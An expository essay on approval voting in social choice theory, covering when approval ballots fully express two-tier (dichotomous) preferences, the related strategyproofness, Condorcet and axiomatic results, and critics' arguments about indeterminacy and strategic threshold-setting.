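# Dichotomous Preferences in Approval Voting: What Approval Ballots Can and Cannot Express

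## Approval ballots and the assumption of two-tier preferences

In approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most marks wins. She can give each candidate only one vote and does not rank them, so her ballot records only which candidates she approves and which she does not. On a ranked ballot, she would order the candidates from best to worst, and on a plurality ballot she could mark only one. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, defined approval voting and proved many of the results that later writers have built on or disputed.

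James Buckley, a conservative, won the 1970 United States Senate race in New York under plurality voting with 39 percent of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37 and 24 percent. With approval ballots, a supporter of either liberal could have marked both. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that Goodell, who came last, would then have won with the approval of about 59 percent of voters, against about 55 percent for each of the others. The estimate depends on how many people would have marked a second name, which plurality ballots do not record.

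Several scientific societies use approval ballots. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) reports that many cities also use them in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend municipal money. Approval voting is studied in social choice theory, which examines how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. Much of the theory of approval voting assumes that voters' preferences, like the ballot, divide the options into two groups.

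### Preferences with ties

Social choice theorists usually assume that a voter choosing among four candidates, a, b, c and d, can compare any two of them, either preferring one or being indifferent. They also assume that her comparisons are consistent, meaning that if she likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, then she likes a at least as much as c. Such a preference order sorts the candidates into tiers. The voter is indifferent among the candidates in a tier and prefers all of them to anyone in a lower tier. In the usual notation, parentheses enclose tied candidates, so (ab)cd means that she likes a and b equally, puts c below them and puts d last.

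| Preference order | Number of tiers | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| (abcd) | 1 | unconcerned |
| (ab)(cd), a(bcd) or (abc)d | 2 | dichotomous |
| (ab)cd, a(bc)d or ab(cd) | 3 | trichotomous |
| abcd | 4 | multichotomous |

Someone choosing a meeting date may well have a two-tier preference. She can attend on some days and not on others, and nothing else about the dates matters to her. If she could join only by telephone on certain days, she would probably have three tiers. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *Dichotomous Preferences*, trace the term "dichotomous preferences" to a 1969 paper by the economist Ken-ichi Inada, who had already described such preferences in 1964 without using the term.

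Authors disagree about whether a voter who is indifferent among all the candidates has dichotomous preferences. Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, say she does, whereas Brams and Fishburn require exactly two tiers. The disagreement matters little in practice, because neither a blank ballot nor a ballot with every name marked changes who wins. Both ballots correspond to complete indifference, as Elkind and Lackner (2015) point out in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*.

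### The ballot and the preference

A voter's preference is how she feels about the candidates, and her ballot is what she reports. Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, presume "no obvious connection between them" because the two can differ greatly in structure and because a voter may misreport her preference to get a better result. A voter with the order abcd has four tiers of preference, but an approval ballot has only two categories, so part of her preference goes unrecorded whichever candidates she marks.

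The assumption of two-tier preferences removes this gap. Each voter has at most two tiers and approves exactly the candidates in the upper one, so her ballot shows her whole preference. The assumption remains common. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) assumes that voters "only distinguish between liked and disliked candidates" and list the liked ones on their ballots. Sometimes the assumption is part of a definition, as in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026), which uses "approval voting" to mean elections in which no voter's ranking has more than two tiers. This shorthand is convenient, but it gives the same name to a voting method and a restriction on voters' preferences, so a reader can easily miss the restriction.

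A weaker assumption can often serve a similar purpose. Under what Barbaro and Kurella call the threshold approach, a voter may have any number of tiers, as long as she approves every candidate above some point in her own order, her approval threshold, and nobody below it. They give the example of a voter who rates six candidates at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and sets her threshold just below the top candidate. Her ballot is consistent with her ratings, but it puts the candidate she rates at 0.8 in the same category as the one she rates at 0.1. It would be a mistake to infer from this that she is indifferent between them.

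Even the threshold approach can fail without tactical voting. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) models voters whose approvals depend partly on the order in which they see the candidates. One of these voters prefers y to z, yet approves x and z but not y.

The two-tier assumption has an ordinal and a numerical form. In the ordinal form, the voter prefers every candidate in one group to every candidate in the other and is indifferent within each group. In the numerical form, each approved candidate is worth 1 to her and every other candidate is worth 0. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) calls these values "approval utilities".

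When a single seat is being filled, a voter with two-tier preferences can compare lotteries over the candidates using only her division of them into good and bad. Suppose she values any good result at g and any bad one at h, where g is larger than h. A lottery that gives her a good result with probability p has an expected value to her of h + p(g − h), so she prefers whichever lottery has the higher p, whatever the values of g and h. Setting them at 1 and 0 makes the expected value equal to p. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003) therefore treat the probability of a good outcome as the natural measure of utility for such voters in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*.

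Treating approvals as numerical values adds assumptions once somebody sums them. A sum over voters gives equal weight to a voter who would be appalled if c won and to one who would hardly mind. A sum over the winners of several seats makes two approved winners worth twice as much to a voter as one, which does not follow from any ordering of individual candidates. Other numbers are also compatible with the same ballot. In participatory budgeting, the candidates are projects with different prices, and *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* also defines "cost utilities", under which an approved project is worth what it costs. A resident who approves a $10,000 bench and a $500,000 playground values them equally under approval utilities, but values the playground fifty times as much under cost utilities.

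### Three readings of a tick

So far, a tick has meant that the voter places the candidate in the upper tier of a two-tier preference. Writers on approval voting have also understood it as a judgement that the candidate is acceptable, and as a tactical move.

Sanver (2009), in *Approval as an Intrinsic Part of Preference*, develops the idea of acceptability. In his model each voter ranks the candidates and also draws a line in her ranking between good and bad, and these two words have a common meaning for all voters. The line carries information that the ranking lacks. Sanver demonstrates this with three voters who keep the same rankings while two of them move their lines:

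| Voter's ranking | Approves at first | Approves after the lines move |
|---|---|---|
| abc | a | a |
| bac | a and b | b |
| cba | c | b and c |

At first a is the only candidate whom a majority finds good, and afterwards b is the only one. A rule that used only the rankings would elect the same candidate both times, so at least once it would violate the standard that a candidate acceptable to a majority should win if there is one. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, likewise collect from each voter both a utility for every candidate and the set of candidates she accepts, which are those whose utility reaches her personal threshold. They aim to decide which options a society should consent to, which may be all of them or none.

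On the tactical reading, a tick is a means to a better result. Laslier and Sanver (2010), in *The Basic Approval Voting Game*, survey a large literature that treats approval as "a mere strategic action with no intrinsic meaning". Brams and Fishburn describe a case in which tactics lead to an odd ballot. A voter ranks four candidates in the order a, b, c, d. All the other voters have two-tier preferences, either (ab)(cd) or (cd)(ab), and approve their upper tier, so without her vote a ties with b and c ties with d. She expects one pair to lead the other by more than one vote but does not know which. If a and b lead, approving a but not b makes her favourite the outright winner. If c and d lead, approving c but not d keeps out d, whom she likes least. Her best ballot therefore approves a and c, although she prefers b to c.

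She would usually know much less than this about the other voters. Brams and Fishburn, in their 2002 chapter, give a rule for large electorates when every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely. Under this rule, she approves every candidate whose value to her exceeds the average value of all the candidates.

One ballot can fit all three readings. Suppose a voter marks a and b. If she has the two-tier order (ab)(cd) and regards a and b as good and the others as bad, then her preference, her judgement and her best tactic all lead to those marks. Another voter values a, b, c and d at 10, 7, 2 and 1, so she has no two-tier preference to report. She still marks a and b if she approves every candidate above her average of 5, or if she finds acceptable anyone worth at least 6. Nobody counting the ballots can tell her from the first voter. With the same values but a standard of acceptability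 of 8, an honest judgement would leave only a on her ballot, and in the divided electorate just described, tactics would lead her to mark a and c.

Blank spaces are even harder to interpret. Lackner and Skowron observe that a voter who leaves a candidate unmarked may oppose him or have no view of him, and she cannot indicate which on an approval ballot.

The meaning of the count depends on how the ticks are interpreted. If ticks report two-tier preferences, a candidate's total is the number of voters who would be as pleased as possible if that candidate won. If they report judgements of acceptability, the total also has an absolute meaning, so most voters consider a winner with only 30 percent approval unacceptable. If voters ticked tactically, the total supports neither conclusion without some account of how they expected others to vote.

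### Sincerity, strategy and majorities

A ballot is sincere if, for every candidate the voter approves, she also approves everyone she likes at least as much. For a voter with the order abcd, a ballot for a and b is sincere, but a ballot for a and c is not, because it leaves out b. Brams and Fishburn, like Laslier and Sanver, use a slightly looser definition, which requires her to approve only the candidates she strictly prefers to one she approves. A voter who likes a and b equally may then sincerely approve just one of them. Under either definition, a sincere ballot can still be tactical, since a voter with several tiers can choose her threshold based on the likely result.

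A ballot is admissible if no other ballot does at least as well for the voter in every situation and better in some. If a voter prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, a vote for *b* alone is inadmissible under approval voting, because also approving *a* can never hurt her and sometimes helps.

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by reporting something other than her true preferences. Majority voting between two candidates is strategyproof because a voter who votes for the candidate she likes less can only help that candidate win. Strategyproofness is much rarer with three or more candidates. Approval voting is strategyproof when every voter has two-tier preferences, but not in general.

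A Condorcet winner is a candidate who loses no head-to-head majority comparison. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that such a candidate should be elected. In Sanver's example, b is the Condorcet winner because two of the three voters prefer b to a and two prefer b to c, but a wins the approval vote under the first set of approvals. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If three voters have the orders abc, bca and cab, every candidate loses a comparison, because a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

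A committee election fills a fixed number of seats at once. Lackner and Skowron give an example with 100 voters and three seats, in which 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Giving the seats to the candidates with the most approvals elects a, b and c, and leaves 34 voters with nobody they approve. A committee of a, d and e includes someone each voter approves, but it gives the one voter who approves e as many approved members as each of the 66. A committee of a, b and d gives two of the three seats to candidates approved by the 66, who are about two-thirds of the voters. The ballots are the same in each case, so the choice depends on how one thinks seats should be shared.

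In an election for one seat, an approval ballot lets voters with two-tier preferences express them fully. The question is whether real preferences are close enough to two tiers for the most approved candidate to be a good choice. When there are several seats, voters have preferences about whole committees, which even a complete and honest list of approved candidates may not reveal. The ballots may then contain too little information to choose a committee that represents the voters fairly.

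## The case for the assumption: with two tiers the ballot says everything

Majority comparisons can form a cycle. Inada proved in 1964 that this cannot happen if every voter sorts the candidates into at most two tiers. A Condorcet winner then always exists, and approval ballots are enough to find one. Much of the theoretical case for approval voting builds on this result.

### Why majorities cannot cycle

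Take any two candidates, a and b, and suppose that every voter approves exactly the candidates in her upper tier. A voter who puts a and b in the same tier is indifferent between them, so the only voters with a preference are those who approve one and not the other. The majority margin of a over b is the number of voters who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. Here that is the number who approve a but not b, minus the number who approve b but not a. Adding the voters who approve both to each of these numbers leaves the difference unchanged, and turns the numbers into the two candidates' approval totals. Hence:

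margin of a over b = approvals of a − approvals of b

So a beats b exactly when a has more approvals. A cycle would require a to have more approvals than b, b more than c, and c more than a, which is impossible. The candidate with the most approvals loses to nobody, and if several candidates share the highest total, they are all Condorcet winners.

Ju (2010), in *Collective Choice for Simple Preferences*, proves Inada's result in a slightly different way. A voter with at most two tiers can order three candidates in only seven ways. Ju counts the voters of each type and adds two inequalities to show that if *a* at least ties with *b*, and *b* at least ties with *c*, then *a* at least ties with *c*.

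An election with 19 voters shows the arithmetic:

| Voters | Preference order | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a(bc) | a |
| 4 | (ab)c | a and b |
| 7 | (bc)a | b and c |
| 2 | c(ab) | c |

Candidate b has 11 approvals, a has 10 and c has 9. In the head-to-head comparisons, b beats a by 7 to 6, b beats c by 4 to 2, and a beats c by 10 to 9. Each margin equals the difference in approvals. Candidate b is the Condorcet winner, although no voter approves only b. A head-to-head "majority" may contain few voters. Only 4 of the 19 voters prefer b to c, and 13 have no preference between those two.

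The equation fails when voters have more than two tiers. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c, and who approves both a and b, adds one to both totals, so her preference for a over b doesn't change the difference between them.

### Why a two-tier voter has no reason to misreport

The equation is useful in an election only if voters approve their upper tiers. Brams and Fishburn showed in their 1978 article that a voter with two tiers can never do better than to approve the upper one.

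A voter with the order (ab)(cd) approves a and b on her honest ballot. If she drops b, she only lowers b's total by one, which changes nothing unless b would otherwise have won or tied for first place. In that case, she risks replacing b with a, whom she likes no better, or with c or d, whom she likes less. If she instead adds c to her honest ballot, she only raises c's total by one. She might help c defeat a or b, which would be worse for her. At best she helps c defeat d, and she is indifferent between those two.

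Any other ballot differs from her honest one by one or more such omissions or additions. She can correct them one at a time, and each correction never makes the result worse for her, however the others vote, and sometimes makes it better. For example, if b and c are tied for first without her vote, approving b but not c elects b.

This argument is a special case of a general result that Brams and Fishburn proved. If a voter is not indifferent among all the candidates, an approval ballot is admissible for her exactly when it includes everyone in her top tier and nobody in her bottom tier. A voter with two tiers therefore has exactly one admissible ballot. If she has more tiers, she may include or omit each candidate in between, so each of these candidates doubles the number of admissible ballots.

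Brams and Fishburn call a voting system strategyproof for a given preference order if only one ballot is admissible for a voter with that order. Approval voting meets this test for every two-tier order. A voter with such an order would have no reason to change her ballot even if she knew exactly how everyone else had voted, so she does not need opinion polls to decide how to vote.

The proof requires some assumptions about ties. One is that a voter who prefers a to b would rather see a win than see the two tie, and would rather see them tie than see b win. Another extends this reasoning to larger ties. Brams and Fishburn think this second assumption is plausible in most situations but concede that it can fail if a further round follows. Suppose a and d tie for elimination before a runoff, and a voter who ranks the candidates abcd expects c to win if a stays in and b to win if d stays in.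 She would then want a, her favourite, to be eliminated.

### Fewer choices than there seem to be

One objection to approval voting is that it gives voters too many options. With four candidates, it allows 15 effectively different ballots, counting a blank ballot and a fully marked one as the same, while plurality voting allows only five, including abstention. Brams and Fishburn reply that a sensible voter considers only admissible ballots, and they count these for each type of preference under approval voting, plurality voting and negative voting. In negative voting, a voter casts one vote either for or against a single candidate. A vote against a candidate subtracts a point, which has the same effect as a vote for all the others.

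| Preference order | Approval voting | Plurality voting | Negative voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(bcd) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (abc)d | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (ab)(cd) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (ab)cd | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ab(cd) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| a(bc)d | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| abcd | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Under approval voting, a voter with any of the two-tier orders in the first three rows has no strategic choice to make. Under plurality voting, a voter with the order (abc)d must choose one of three candidates she likes equally, and the best choice depends on which of them the other opponents of d support. Negative voting lets her vote against d, but it gives a voter with the order (ab)(cd) four ballots to consider. Approval voting's advantage is less consistent in the lower rows. For a(bc)d, it leaves more admissible ballots than either of the other systems.

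### Electing the Condorcet winner

If every voter has two tiers and casts her only admissible ballot, the approval totals rank each pair of candidates as a majority vote between them would. Brams and Fishburn proved that approval voting then elects exactly the Condorcet winners, and that no other system in a large class guarantees this.

The class consists of single-round voting systems without ranking, in which the candidate with the most marks wins. The systems differ only in how many candidates a voter may mark. Plurality voting allows one, another system might require exactly two, and approval voting allows any number.

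Brams and Fishburn describe a pattern in which plurality voting can go wrong. Suppose that, of 101 voters, one has the order a(bc), fifty have b(ac) and fifty have (ac)b. With approval ballots, a wins with 51 approvals, against 50 each for b and c. With plurality ballots, the fifty voters who like a and c equally must choose between them. If two choose c and the other 48 choose a, then b beats a by 50 votes to 49, although 51 of the 101 voters prefer a to b.

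Every other system in the class can fail in a similar way. Suppose a system does not let voters mark exactly k names, and every voter has exactly k candidates in her upper tier. Her admissible ballots must then contain either fewer or more than k names.

If voters mark fewer candidates than they like, they may all leave out the same popular one. Suppose one voter has the order (ab)c and another has (ac)b. Both like a, but under plurality voting the first may mark b and the second c, so a gets no votes. If voters must mark more candidates than they like, they may all add the same unpopular one. Suppose the rules require exactly two marks and two voters have the orders b(ac) and c(ab). If both add a, then a wins with two marks, although neither voter likes a.

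These are possible failures, and voters who coordinated well would avoid them. With approval ballots and two tiers, they have no need to coordinate.

This comparison leaves out ranked ballots, so a ranked method might do equally well or better. Under the Borda count, a well-known ranked method, a voter with four candidates gives three points to her first choice, two to her second, one to her third and none to her last. Suppose that tied candidates share equally the points for the places they occupy. A voter with the order a(bcd) then gives three points to a and one to each of the others. With (ab)(cd), she gives two and a half points each to a and b, and half a point each to c and d. With (abc)d, she gives two points each to a, b and c, and none to d. In every case an upper-tier candidate gets exactly two points more than a lower-tier one, so the Borda totals put the candidates in the same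 order as the approval totals.

Vorsatz (2004), in *Scoring Rules on Dichotomous Preferences*, proved that the Borda count and approval voting choose the same winners when all voters have two tiers. A scoring rule awards points according to places in each voter's ranking, and he also showed that the Borda count is the only strategyproof scoring rule for such voters. If only first place earned a point, for example, a voter with the order (ab)(cd) would give half a point each to a and b. When b has no chance of winning, she could do better by claiming to prefer a to b, which would give a the whole point.

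Simple majority comparison and the Borda count often disagree, and theorists have disagreed about which is better since Condorcet criticised Borda's method in the eighteenth century. When voters have two-tier preferences, both methods give the same result as counting approvals. A ranked ballot would then collect no more information than an approval ballot.

### What survives with three tiers

Brams and Fishburn call a voting system sincere for a preference order if every admissible ballot is sincere for a voter with that order. All the unranked systems they compare are sincere when voters have two tiers. Under plurality voting, for example, a voter with the order (ab)c marks either a or b, her two favourites.

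Approval voting is the only system in the class that is sincere for every three-tier order. An admissible ballot includes the whole top tier and nobody from the bottom, so the voter only decides which middle candidates to approve. With such a ballot, she can never approve someone while leaving out a candidate she strictly prefers. Under plurality voting, a voter who prefers a to b and b to c may have good reason to vote for b if she thinks a cannot win.

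This result depends on the looser definition of sincerity, because a voter with the order a(bc)d has an admissible ballot that approves a and b but not c, whom she likes as much as b. With four or more tiers, no system in the class is always sincere, even under the looser definition.

Approval voting is no longer strategyproof once a voter has three tiers. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c has two admissible ballots, one for a alone and one for both a and b. If the other voters have given b and c 40 approvals each and a only 20, she should also approve b, so that b beats c. If they have instead given a and b 40 each and c only 20, approving both would leave a and b tied, whereas approving a alone elects her favourite. Both ballots are sincere, but which is better depends on the other votes. Every unranked system has this problem, since each gives a voter with three or more tiers at least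 two admissible ballots.

### Deriving approval voting from axioms

The results so far compare approval voting with particular alternatives. Social choice theorists have also listed properties that a good method should have and worked out which methods have them all. The model for this work is a theorem about two-candidate elections that Kenneth May published in 1952. He showed that majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and breaks a tie in favour of a candidate who gains support.

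Vorsatz (2007), in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, extended this theorem to any number of candidates, provided that voters have two-tier preferences. He proved that approval voting is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

- Anonymity: if voters exchange preferences with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if candidates exchange places in every voter's preferences, they exchange places in the result.
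- Strategyproofness: no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences.
- Strict monotonicity: if x wins or ties against y while some voter is indifferent between them, and she then comes to prefer x, x wins outright.

Vorsatz also needs two conditions that connect elections with different candidates or voters. Maurer's thesis *Approval Voting* (2007) sets out both, along with the proof. First, when some candidates withdraw and at least one winner remains, the remaining winners must be the winners of the smaller election. Second, in a contest between two candidates, adding voters who are indifferent between them must not change the result.

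The proof starts with two candidates, x and y. Neutrality and strategyproofness imply that the outcome depends only on how each voter compares x with y. By anonymity, only the number of voters on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, neutrality requires a tie. If x has one more supporter than y, the outcome would be a tie if one of x's supporters were indifferent, so by strict monotonicity x wins when that voter prefers x. Repeating this step covers larger leads, and the condition about withdrawals extends the result from two candidates to any number.

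Few people would object to anonymity or neutrality in a public election, though a committee whose chair has a double vote gives up anonymity. Strategyproofness is a much stronger axiom, and it can be satisfied here only because preferences are restricted to two tiers.

Maniquet and Mongin asked what happens to Arrow's impossibility theorem under the same restriction. Kenneth Arrow considered methods that turn the preferences of individual voters into a collective ranking, which may contain ties. He proved that, with three or more candidates and no restriction on voters' preferences, no such method satisfies three conditions:

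- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter compares those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preference for one candidate over another always prevails.

With two-tier preferences the conditions are compatible, because ranking candidates by their number of approvals satisfies all of them. Independence holds because, by the margin equation, a's approvals minus b's approvals equals the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a, so preferences about c cannot affect the difference.

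Maniquet and Mongin went further and showed that this is the only possible ranking if one strengthens non-dictatorship to anonymity and adds Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference requires candidates to tie in the collective ranking if every voter is indifferent between them. Unlike Vorsatz, Maniquet and Mongin do not assume neutrality, because it follows from their other conditions. Suppose every voter is indifferent between a and c, and between b and d. By Pareto indifference, a ties with c and b ties with d, so the collective ranking must order c and d as it orders a and b. Independence extends this conclusion to any case in which voters compare c with d as they compared a with b.

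Suppose that equally many voters prefer a to b and b to a. If the two groups exchange preferences, anonymity requires the collective ranking to stay the same, while neutrality requires any collective preference between a and b to reverse, so a and b must tie. Maniquet and Mongin then use weak Pareto, together with the other conditions, to show that extra supporters on one side must break the tie.

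Independence rules out, for example, a method that divides each voter's single vote equally among the candidates she approves. If one voter approves a and another approves b and c, then a has one vote and b has half. If the second voter stops approving c, b rises to one vote and ties with a, although neither voter has changed her mind about a and b.

Restricting voters to two tiers helps only if the collective ranking can have more. Maniquet and Mongin proved that if the group's preference must also have at most two tiers, independence and weak Pareto again lead to a dictator. Suppose a group puts the most approved candidates in its upper tier and everyone else in its lower tier. When one voter approves only a and another approves only c, the group ranks a and c above b. If the first voter then approves c as well, c alone has the most approvals, and a drops into the lower tier with b. This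 violates independence, because the first voter still prefers a to b and the second is still indifferent between them.

This impossibility affects a group that wants to combine its votes into a single two-tier ranking of the candidates, but not a group that uses approval voting just to elect someone. A group that elects c need not regard all the losers as equally bad, and the approval totals still rank them.

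Brandl and Peters have since collected eight characterisations of approval voting in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*. Other work considers only the ballots and assumes nothing about preferences. Ju describes a 1979 theorem by Fishburn, which Carlos Alós-Ferrer later simplified. It shows that approval voting is the only rule that meets three requirements. If there is only one voter, the candidates she approves win. If two groups vote separately and have winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the groups combine their ballots. If all candidates have equally many approvals, they all tie. These requirements justify a way of counting approval ballots, whatever voters mean by their approvals.

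### Conditions attached to the theorems

*Approval voting without ballot restrictions* points out that the axiomatic studies start by assuming that information about voters' opinions comes as approval ballots or two-tier preferences, and then consider how to combine it. Their theorems are therefore not evidence that voters have such preferences, or that an election should collect only this information. Vorsatz's theorem gives someone who doubts the assumption no reason to prefer approval voting to a method that uses rankings.

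A voter with two tiers has one admissible ballot whatever the other voters prefer, but the guarantee of electing a Condorcet winner depends on the whole electorate, although a few exceptions need not upset it. Even if everyone votes sincerely in the strict sense, a voter with three or more tiers may approve both or neither of two candidates she does not like equally. Each voter who does so moves the difference in their approvals by one from the true majority margin. So if 30 voters in a large electorate have more than two tiers, a candidate who leads every rival by at least 31 approvals is still the Condorcet winner. In a close election, or one in which most voters have several tiers, the approval totals don't guarantee this.

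Even when all the assumptions hold, the winner need not be popular. If 100 voters each approve one of ten candidates, a candidate with 15 approvals may be the Condorcet winner even though the other 85 voters place that candidate in their lower tier. The theorem guarantees only that no rival would beat the winner head-to-head.

The strategyproofness guarantees apply to single-seat elections. With several seats, strategyproofness conflicts with proportional representation, as *Approval with Runoff* (2022) notes.

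Brams and Fishburn did not assume that all voters have two tiers, and they acknowledged that comparisons between voting systems are much less clear when some voters have more. They thought it reasonable to expect many voters to have two or three tiers when a race has relatively few candidates, but made no such claim about races with more candidates. With three candidates, no voter can have more than three tiers, so approval voting is sure to be sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense. But a voter who strictly ranks the three candidates still has two admissible ballots, and must decide whether to approve her second choice.

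## The case against: one ranking allows many honest ballots

A voter who sorts the candidates into two tiers has one honest ballot, which is also her best. A voter who strictly ranks m candidates has m − 1 honest ballots, not counting the blank and full ones, because she can approve her favourite, her top two, and so on, down to everyone except her last choice. She has two honest ballots when there are three candidates and nine when there are ten, so telling her to vote honestly does not settle which candidates she should approve.

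Niemi (1984) criticised approval voting for this reason in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*. He accepted the favourable results for two-tier preferences but called the assumption behind them "contrived and empirically unlikely". With more than two tiers, he argued, the existence of several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". A voter who only wants to be honest must still choose among her honest ballots. Because her ranking gives her no reason to prefer one, she starts to consider their likely effect on the result, which depends on how other people vote.

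Niemi objected that approval voting makes people vote tactically even if they have no wish to misreport their preferences, not that it pushes them into insincere ballots. He also showed that approval voting can fail to elect a Condorcet winner when voters all anticipate one another's tactics.

### Nine voters, three possible winners

Suppose four voters rank the candidates abc, three rank them bca and two rank them cba. Candidate b beats a by 5 votes to 4 and beats c by 7 to 2, so b is the Condorcet winner. Candidate a also loses to c by 5 to 4, and so loses both head-to-head comparisons. The approval result depends on who marks a second name:

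| Who also approves a second choice | Approvals of a | Approvals of b | Approvals of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 3 | 2 | a |
| The abc voters only | 4 | 7 | 2 | b |
| The bca voters only | 4 | 3 | 5 | c |

Every ballot in the table is sincere, and nobody's ranking changes from one row to the next.

Each of the nine voters has two sincere ballots, so together they can vote sincerely in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Candidate b, the Condorcet winner, wins outright in 441 of these, c in 7 and a in 4, and the remaining 60 produce ties for first place. If every voter tossed a coin to decide whether to approve her second choice, b would win outright about 86 percent of the time. But real voters may share a habit, and if all nine are used to marking only one name, a wins.

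### Indeterminate or responsive?

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1985), in *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*, showed that such examples exist for a large family of voting methods. They call a method "stochastic" if, for some electorate with fixed rankings, the candidates can finish in every possible order, depending only on how voters choose to have their rankings counted. They proved that, with three or more candidates, every method that gives voters a real choice in how their rankings are counted is stochastic. Approval voting gives them this choice because a voter can approve only her top candidate, her top two, and so on.

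An example with six voters shows why this holds for approval voting with three candidates. Each voter has a different one of the six possible rankings. If they all approve only their favourites, each candidate gets two votes. Each candidate is also the second choice of two voters. If both voters who rank a second also approve a, and one of the two who rank b second also approves b, the totals become 4 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c. The six rankings are symmetric between the candidates, so the same method can produce any other order.

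In Saari and Van Newenhizen's example, 15 voters rank three candidates: six rank them acb, five bca and four cba. They write that any outcome is possible, which is slightly too strong. The candidates cannot finish in the order a, c, b, because a always gets exactly 6 approvals and b gets at least 5, so c would need a total strictly between 5 and 6. With twice as many voters of each type, all six orders are possible.

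They also proved that an approval election can be this indeterminate even when there is a Condorcet winner and plurality voting would elect that candidate. *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (1988) describes this combination as "probable", a word the 1985 paper uses for an event whose probability is above zero. Their examples would therefore still hold if a few voters changed their minds, but the theorems do not show that such cases are common.

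Saari and Van Newenhizen favour the Borda count over approval voting. The Borda count counts each ranking in only one way. They proved that, among methods that award fixed points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda count never puts a Condorcet winner last.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, did not dispute the theorem but argued that its authors had misread it. The freedom to choose among sincere ballots, they argued, lets voters take into account how strongly they prefer one candidate to another, which rankings do not record.

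The nine voters can illustrate this argument. Suppose each voter values her favourite at 10, her second choice at either 9 or 1, and her last choice at 0. If she approves every candidate worth more than her average value for the three, she approves a second choice worth 9 but not one worth 1.

| Who values her second choice at 9 | Approvals of a, b, c | Total value of a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
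| Nobody | 4, 3, 2 | 40, 36, 23 | a |
| The abc voters only | 4, 7, 2 | 40, 68, 23 | b |
| The bca voters only | 4, 3, 5 | 40, 36, 47 | c |

The approvals are the same as before, but now each winner is the candidate with the highest total value. Electing b every time, based on the rankings, would give voters less total value in the first and last rows.

I chose these numbers to suit the argument, which depends on voters setting their thresholds by strength of preference. If the abc voters value b at 9 but mark only a out of habit, a wins with a total value of 40, although b's total is 68. Comparing these totals also requires assuming that one voter's 9 equals another's.

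The two sides disagree about what a voter's opinion consists of. If it is only her ranking, two ballots based on the same ranking differ by accident, and an election decided by that difference is partly arbitrary. If it also includes how strongly she prefers some candidates to others, or which ones she finds acceptable, a method that ignores the difference between those ballots discards evidence. The theorem cannot settle this, because it concerns only what can happen when rankings stay fixed. The reply also does not prove that voters' approval thresholds follow strength of preference closely enough to improve the result.

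In a rejoinder, the two critics objected that their opponents had praised the flexibility of approval voting without weighing its drawbacks. They argued that most possible electorates allow indeterminate results, and that small groups can change the winner by changing how many names they mark. The nine-voter election supports the point about small groups. When everyone marks one name, a leads b by one vote, and the two cba voters can elect b, their second choice, by approving b as well as c. But an electorate can allow many results and still produce one of them most of the time, as with the coin tosses.

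Sincere voting also limits who can win. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, worked out which candidates sincere voters can elect when their rankings are strict. Candidate x does best if voters who rank x last approve only their first choice, while all other voters approve x and every candidate they prefer to x. A rival y then gains on x only among voters who rank y first and x last. So x cannot win if, for some y, these voters outnumber those who prefer x to y.

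In one of Brams and Sanver's examples, three voters rank the candidates abcd, two rank them bcad and two rank them dbca. Three voters put a first and d last, and only two prefer d to a, so no set of sincere ballots elects d. Sincere ballots can always elect a Condorcet winner, but they can also elect some candidates who lose every head-to-head comparison. Brams and Sanver accept this because they think voters' judgements of who is acceptable should count for more than head-to-head majorities.

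### How a rational voter sets her threshold

A voter who cares only about who wins can ignore situations where her ballot makes no difference. Robert Weber's article, also called *Approval Voting*, describes her decision in terms of close races. Let u(i) be candidate i's value to her, and let p(i, j) be the chance that i and j are nearly tied for first place. Approving i helps i against every rival j, so she should approve i if the sum of p(i, j) × (u(i) − u(j)) over all rivals is positive.

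The rule becomes simpler if each candidate i has a certain chance q(i) of being in contention, whoever the opponent is. If these chances are scaled to add up to 1 and p(i, j) is proportional to q(i) × q(j), the sum is proportional to q(i) × (u(i) − E), where E is the average value of the candidates weighted by their chances. The voter should therefore approve every candidate worth more to her than E. If she takes q(i) as i's chance of winning, E is the value she expects from the winner.

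Suppose she values a, b, c and d at 10, 7, 4 and 0. Polls can lead her to use any of her three sincere ballots:

| What she expects | Chances of a, b, c, d | Expected value of the winner | She approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates equally likely to win | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 5.25 | a and b |
| a and b are ahead | 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 7.2 | a |
| c and d are ahead | 5%, 5%, 45%, 45% | 2.65 | a, b and c |

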